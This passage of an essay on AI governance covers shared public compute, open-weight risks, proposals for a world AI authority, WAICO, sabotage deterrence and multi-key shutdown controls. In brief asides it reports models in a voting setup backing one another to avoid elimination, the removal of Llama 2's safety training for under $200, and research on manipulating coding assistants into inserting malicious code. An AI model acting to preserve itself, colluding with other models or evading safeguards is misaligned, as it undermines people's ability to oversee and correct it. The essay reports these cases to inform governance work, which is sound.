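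Every organisation that provides resources, including the companies, has a representative on the matching committee, but users have none. The companies' presence could discourage a researcher who wants to look for flaws in a donor's model. Applicants who need only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. A new operations centre will set up a user forum, which may give researchers more influence, but Ostrom's third principle requires that users help make the rules, not only comment on them.

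Michael and Middelkoop's guide mentions no penalties for breaking NAIRR's rules. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* describes how another American programme, INCITE, takes back computing time in stages when researchers reserve it and don't use it. ALCF is a public supercomputing centre near Chicago. On 1 May, a project that has used less than 15% of its time can lose up to 15% of the unused balance, and one that has used less than 10% can lose up to 30%. By 1 September, a project still below 10% can lose up to 75%. If a project with a million hours has used only 80,000 by May, the centre can take back up to 276,000 hours and give them to someone else. Staff first discuss each case with the researchers, who may have a good reason for the delay.

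BigScience was a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, organised by the AI company Hugging Face. In 2022 it released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that handles 46 human languages. The researchers trained it on a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. Its licence bans a list of harmful uses, and anyone who adapts the model has to pass on the same bans. Enforcing them requires someone to discover a violation and go to court.

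Garrido-Merchán treats BLOOM as an example of the kind of commons that lasts, because its makers shared computing power, documentation and the model itself. However, BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, lasted only about a year, and the model soon fell behind newer ones. The weights will survive as long as someone keeps a copy, but the group that governed them has largely moved on. Public institutions can still build models, as two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre showed in 2025 with Apertus, whose training data they documented openly.

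Hospitals that cannot legally share patient records use a different method, called federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own records and sends the changes to the model, but not the records, to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends back the improved model, and the process repeats. But a hospital that sends bad changes can spoil the model for the others, whose only real penalty is to exclude it.

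### How small the public programmes are

NSF is paying $35 million over five years for NAIRR's operations centre. It has also launched a $100 million programme for regional AI centres, according to ExecutiveGov. Together with the $83 million for data infrastructure, these come to $218 million, not counting the supercomputers. Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025 on data centres and other capital investment, or roughly $200 million a day.

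The gap in chips is also large. In January, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) listed government-supported machines with 1,360 of Nvidia's H100 chips or close relatives, along with some older and more specialised chips. Many of these machines also serve researchers outside NAIRR. Meta said it would buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, according to *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET estimated that all the computing power allocated to the early pilot could have trained a model like GPT-3.5 once but not one like GPT-4.

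Companies donate some of NAIRR's computing power. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had promised a million hours on H100 chips, which equals about 114 chips running for a year. Meta used about 31 million such hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Companies can also stop donating, and Dahan's slides appear to list the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

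Kostakis and Tympas reply that communities do not need enormous computing power, because small specialised models can match large ones at particular tasks. Te Hiku Media's speech model supports this claim for transcription. The claim is much less likely to hold for the most capable general models, so shared computing programmes of this size will not give the public much control over those models.

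### Free riders and openness in name only

Large companies can also take from a commons without giving much back. Kostakis and Tympas note that the biggest technology companies built their businesses on free software such as Linux, while many of the volunteers who wrote it earned nothing from it. But companies also employ many of the engineers who maintain Linux, because they depend on it. Heavy users may therefore pay for the upkeep of a commons when they would suffer most from its neglect. Some licences require anyone who publishes an improved version to share it on the same terms.

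A company can also call a model open while keeping control of the resources needed to build it. Garrido-Merchán cites David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who argued in 2024 that many "open" AI systems are closed in practice. People who download the weights can run and adapt the model, but without the training data and the chips they cannot reproduce it or build its successor. Meta called its Llama models open source, although it did not publish their training data and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission to use them.

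In Ostrom's terms, publishing weights under a permissive licence creates open access rather than a commons. Anyone can use the model, but users have no say in what the developer does next.

### When nobody can take a model back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve the safeguards, but it can do none of this for copies of the weights that people have downloaded. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

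A community that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the right to exclude anyone from using it. If a million people download a dangerous model and one in 100,000 wants to do serious harm, ten such people have a copy that nobody can switch off. Keeping weights private is not completely safe either, since someone might steal them or misuse the model without the developer noticing.

Defenders of open models argue that openness lets more people find and fix problems. Kostakis and Tympas describe an experiment by the YouTuber PewDiePie, who had several AI models vote on the best answer to a question and told them he would eliminate those with too few votes. The models began voting for one another to avoid elimination, even when this produced worse answers. He noticed because he ran the whole system himself, and he solved the problem by switching to simpler models. This is only an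 anecdote, but it shows why outsiders want to see how AI systems work. The same control would also let a malicious user remove a safeguard.

Public computing power has helped with such scrutiny. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette who showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Developers can use these findings to protect their products. But a fix to a published model helps only the people who install it, and attackers have no reason to install it.

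Defenders of open weights also say that critics exaggerate the added danger. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that the danger should be measured by how much harm open weights make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or an internet search. They found little evidence of such harm for the misuses that critics cited most. That was a fair criticism of the evidence at the time, but it concerned much weaker models than those of late 2026, so the added danger has to be judged again for each new generation before release.

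The last argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from controlling AI. They give customers an alternative if a company raises its prices or shuts them out, and they let a community adapt a model to its own language. But they do little to spread the ability to build the next model, which still requires huge numbers of chips. They can also make it harder for developers to slow down together, because one developer that publishes a powerful model gives every rival a way to catch up.

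A commons can limit who uses it, as Te Hiku Media's licence shows. A community could keep a powerful model on a shared server, let members use it and suspend those who break the rules. It could also let approved researchers study the model's internal workings without giving them a copy. The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University already lets researchers examine the internal computations of large models on a shared supercomputer. Whoever runs such a server could still turn away critics or ignore misuse by friends, so its users would need a vote on who gets access and a way to appeal decisions.

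## One world authority for AI, or several

A community can suspend a member who misuses its shared model, but nobody can suspend a country. Hobbes saw no need for a ruler over states, because they could protect their own subjects, but some writers on AI doubt that they still can. The case for a world authority has four premises:

1. A single failure with AI, anywhere, can harm everyone.
2. Some party will eventually break any agreement to prevent one.
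3. Only an authority stronger than every party can stop the breach.
4. People can build such an authority and keep it accountable.

If each of the four premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. The premises may also hold for some AI dangers but not others.

### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the fullest defence of the first premise. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

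Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other people would rediscover the method, and deterrence would fail because some people would destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught. If one person in a million would do this, there are about 8,000 such people in the world.

Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. His remedies are extremely effective policing within states, probably with constant surveillance, and a global institution that can compel states.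 Some dangers would require both, since a pandemic could start in one country that refused to watch its citizens and spread to all the others. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not judge whether the benefits of such powers would outweigh their dangers.

A model that let anyone design a pandemic virus would resemble the easy bomb. But a biased hiring program harms people only where employers use it, and the break-in at Hugging Face did not spread to every company that uses computers. The first premise therefore supports worldwide rules only for the few dangers that could cross every border before anyone contained them.

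### Who could cheat

If an agreement has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one is 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. An agreement that has to last only until safety research catches up could well hold, while a permanent one would probably fail at some point.

Few organisations can currently afford to train the most capable models, so few could cheat in a way that mattered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. But more organisations will be able to cheat as better methods reduce the computing power needed.

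### Proposals for an agency or a joint project

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval, and it would monitor them. It would also ban some research into better training methods, because those would otherwise let developers get around the limit.

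Intelligence agencies and police would look for AI chips by tracing sales, monitoring electricity use and talking to whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach each level, assuming one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second.

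| Chips | 10²² (needs approval) | 10²⁴ (banned) | 10²⁶ (California's threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A small hidden cluster could pass the approval level within a week, but inspectors would have time to find it before it broke the ban. A large data centre could break the ban in an afternoon, so visits every few months would not be enough. Someone would have to monitor it continuously or build limits into its chips.

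Other proposals would put development itself under international control. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes some organisations that could serve as models. The United States could have built a satellite communications system alone but gave up some control to an international body, Intelsat, for good publicity. In ITER, which is developing fusion power, the European Union has about 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%. The International Seabed Authority did not weight its votes, and the United States did not join.

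These cases suggest that powerful states will share a project if they get something in return or keep a larger say. ITER also shows how slow a joint project can be. Its members signed their agreement in 2006, and research operations are not expected to begin until 2034. That pace would be tolerable for a joint AI project if everyone else had stopped, but the project could not keep up with a rival that was still racing.

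### Whether it takes a power above every state

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition whose executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, each running its own checks on the other. Against a weaker state, the coalition could use export controls, sanctions and eventually other ways of disrupting an AI project. But the United States and China could face comparable pressure only from each other. The coalition would therefore not be a world government, because it would have superior power over every state except the two most likely to build superintelligence.

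The plan may still work. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back without a ruler, and Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals without one. The third premise is therefore too strong. Rivals can restrain each other when they can see a breach and respond before it becomes decisive.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes, more pessimistically, that the signatories could not halt one another's AI development. Their main reason to comply would then be the damage to their reputation if they cheated. A government that expected cheating to give it lasting dominance might accept that damage.

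### Seizure, capture and worldwide error

The fourth premise is the weakest. A joint project would be especially dangerous if someone seized it, because whoever ran it would control the most capable AI, and the rest of the world would have given up the means to build its own. An inspection agency would not need advanced AI, but its officials could still approve allies' projects and block rivals'. Bostrom concedes that if an ideology or interest group captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. People who live under a bad national government can at least point to other countries, and some can move to one.

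Scher and colleagues reply that the present course would concentrate power even more, since one to ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence. This is a good reply to someone who would let the race continue, but a weaker one to someone who wants several authorities to restrain the company.

A world authority could also make an honest mistake and impose it on everyone. Suppose any regulator has a 5% chance of approving a kind of training that is in fact dangerous. With a single world authority, there would be a 5% chance that this training is approved everywhere.

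| | One authority | Ten independent regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one approves it | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that all approve it | 5% | Almost zero |

If one approval anywhere could cause a worldwide disaster, a single authority is eight times safer than ten regulators. If the harm stays within the country that approved the training, each country faces the same 5% risk either way, but with ten regulators the others can learn from the first failure. Real regulators copy one another, so their mistakes would be less independent than the example assumes. Still, the example gives a reason to have one authority for dangers that cross every border and several for the rest.

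### The regime complex for AI

AI already has a regime complex, which is a set of overlapping international institutions on one issue, with none ranked above the rest. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes roughly six weeks in 2026 in which G7 leaders met AI executives in France, the United Nations convened all 193 of its members in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and China prepared to host a conference in Shanghai. In 2025, Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg mapped more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found that they were concentrated in Europe and differed little in function.

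Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international institutions to compare one central body with many. They found that a central body has advantages in efficiency and political power, but that it can be slow and brittle and has difficulty combining demanding rules with wide membership.

The World Trade Organization shows how brittle a single global authority can be. Its appeals body stopped hearing new cases in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. The European Union and other members then set up a substitute among themselves, which helped them but did not bind the United States.

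With several bodies, governments and companies can take a dispute to whichever seems most favourable, which is called forum shopping. A central body may be able to prevent this. However, Cihon and colleagues point out that forum shopping can be beneficial. For example, a poor country that gets no hearing in one organisation may get one in another. They also point out that separate institutions may learn to coordinate by themselves.

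### A rival centre in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the treaty. The founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, but not the United States.

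In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the plan for WAICO with 14 other institutions and agreements. They scored how much each emphasised sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted scores for rights and safety. WAICO got +2 and the EU's AI Act got −2. Only WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative combined a clear emphasis on sovereignty and development with membership open to every state and no test of political values. The researchers relied on their own judgement for the scores and did not test whether other people would give the same ones.

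Before the treaty was signed, they also predicted that WAICO would set no political condition for joining, which was correct. They expected its members to overlap little with those of the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by rich democracies. Brazil and Serbia have joined both, so the division is not complete.

According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO is meant to help members build AI capacity, align their rules and technical standards, and work with the UN. None of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspecting or punishing developers. WAICO could therefore compete with Western bodies over standards and influence, but it could not stop a dangerous training run.

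WAICO's rules also allow a minority of members to decide. Its council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum, and if they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can carry a decision. If all 38 founders ratify the treaty, 26 would make a quorum and 18 could carry a vote. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, so at first two governments could decide for the whole organisation.

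### Who holds the power

Having many institutions does not mean that any of them can restrain a developer. Chesterman (2026) makes this criticism in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, one of the researchers who compared central and fragmented governance. He objects that Maas keeps asking what "we" should do about AI without explaining why the people who hold power would do it. A few private companies decide what to build, how quickly and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect its principles.

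Chesterman thinks states still have some power over AI, since American export controls limit who can buy advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of some models' weights, but the next administration declined to enforce that rule. A state's power over AI therefore depends on whether its current government is willing to use it.

This criticism also applies to a world authority, which would depend on governments to control their own companies. It is more damaging to the present regime complex, because most of its agreements are not binding. Chesterman also observes that major international institutions have usually followed a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. People who fear an irreversible AI disaster cannot wait for one to prompt a new institution.

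### A state that refuses every rule

If a government signed no AI agreements and invited developers to train whatever they liked on its territory, independent authorities could respond without a world government. Chip-making countries could refuse to sell it chips, banks and insurers could refuse its business, and its neighbours could tax its exports. A few governments could cut off much of the supply of the most advanced chips, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them.

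Such a boycott works only if every important supplier takes part. If there are three and each has a 90% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all three do is about 73%. A boycott also leaves the state with the chips it already has. A central authority could coordinate the suppliers, but it would not automatically do better. The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

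If the United States or China refuses, a boycott would be much harder to organise and could fail. Other countries would then have to offer the refusing state something it wants, accept the danger or threaten its AI projects directly.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. A government that sees a rival approaching a decisive lead can steal information, corrupt the rival's training runs through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If each government expects this, none has much to gain from seeking such a lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

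Deterrence by sabotage needs no treaty or trust, and it applies even to a superpower that refuses every rule. It could also make inspections more attractive, because a government that lets inspectors in can show that there is no reason to attack it.

Much depends on how well governments can judge one another's progress. Let *p* be the chance, in a government's estimate, that a rival's project will bring lasting dominance, and *L* the loss it would then suffer. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage starts a war, and *W* the loss from that war. If sabotage is sure to work, it pays when

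*p* × *L* > *q* × *W*.

If a war would be twice as bad as being dominated, and sabotage has a 10% chance of starting one, the government will sabotage its rival once it puts the rival's chance of dominance, *p*, above 20%. A rival that puts its own chance at 5% might think it is safe, but a government that puts it at 30% would still attack.

Such disagreements are likely because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Two governments could each conclude that they would win a war. Repeated sabotage adds to the danger. If each attack has a 5% chance of starting a war, one attack a year brings the chance to about 40% over a decade.

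Sabotage may also delay a program only briefly. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly expanded its nuclear program. A computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Governments could respond to sabotage of AI projects by spreading training across many hidden sites.

Above all, the threat of attack protects the balance of power rather than safety. Two governments that advance at the same speed have little reason to attack each other, even if both are building systems that neither can control. Rendall and colleagues list this loss of control as one of three dangers of an AI race, along with war and being overtaken.

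### A few prohibitions and many regulators

A mixed design would give an international body a short list of prohibitions and leave everything else to existing authorities. A prohibition would belong on the list if one breach could harm every country, inspectors could detect the breach, and rival governments each had a reason to want the rule.

A ban on training AI above an agreed limit without inspection could meet all three conditions. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons meets the first and third but probably not the second, because a government is unlikely to let foreigners examine its launch software. Chesterman thinks the most important missing rule is one against AI that people could not control or contain. Inspectors would struggle to test for that directly, so they might have to rely on a training limit until better tests exist.

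| | Central prohibitions | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| **What they cover** | Training above the limit without inspection | Privacy, liability, AI in medicine and hiring |
| **Who sets them** | Member states, by treaty | National and local governments, professional bodies |
| **Who detects a breach** | International inspectors and each power's own intelligence services | Regulators, auditors, customers and victims |
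| **Who punishes it** | Member states together | Regulators and courts |
| **If that fails** | Members cut off chips, then impose wider sanctions | Another authority acts, or victims sue |

When many regulators write most of the rules, companies are often unsure which ones to follow. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, points to collections of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 international standards. The report recommends making rules overlap on purpose. For example, regulators in two countries could accept the same safety test while setting different pass marks.

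The international body would not need sole control of enforcement either. Finke describes proposals in which countries hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it from running by withholding them. Suppose five countries hold keys to a data centre, and each independently has an 80% chance of noticing a real breach and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm.

| Countries needed to stop the data centre | Stops a real breach | Stops it by mistake |
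|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 41% |
| Any three | 94% | 0.9% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of the five keys prevents nearly all the mistakes and stops most breaches, without giving any one government control. But if three of the key-holders are allies, they could shut down a rival's data centre for their own advantage. The United States and China would each want enough friendly key-holders to prevent that, but those key-holders could also block a shutdown when the country they support commits a breach.

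Rivals might keep to a few prohibitions while competing over everything else. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, suggests that technical cooperation on AI could survive hostility between governments, as energy trade between Russia and the European Union did for years. But such cooperation could also break down, as most of the gas trade did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Verification and consent

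To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and whether their owners are using them to train new models or to run existing ones. Newly made chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would also have to find the chips already sold, since each side would suspect the other of hiding some. If the agreement restricts research too, inspectors would have to interview researchers. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary research skills. This monitoring could expose company and military secrets.

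No limit on AI training would work without the consent of the United States and China. A coalition to enforce one would next need the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and then the countries that host large data centres. Governments can compel their own companies by law, but inspectors would still need the companies' engineers to explain how the data centres work.

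Most of the people at risk live outside the two leading AI powers. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A council of the two leading powers would be almost exactly the arrangement he rejects. As a compromise, the powers with the most chips could run the inspections, while all members voted on which prohibitions to keep and received the inspectors' findings. The two leading powers might refuse to be outvoted, as the United States did over the seabed.

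Governments would also want to know how the limit could end. Finke surveyed treaties on subjects including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the climate, and found none that sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limit. This would also stop the authority from becoming permanent by default. But developers who expected the limit to expire could stockpile chips and race as soon as it did.

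Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about as long. The other members could use that time to negotiate or prepare. But a large data centre can pass even California's threshold in 12 days, so the notice would protect them only if inspectors could keep monitoring until the last day of the notice period.
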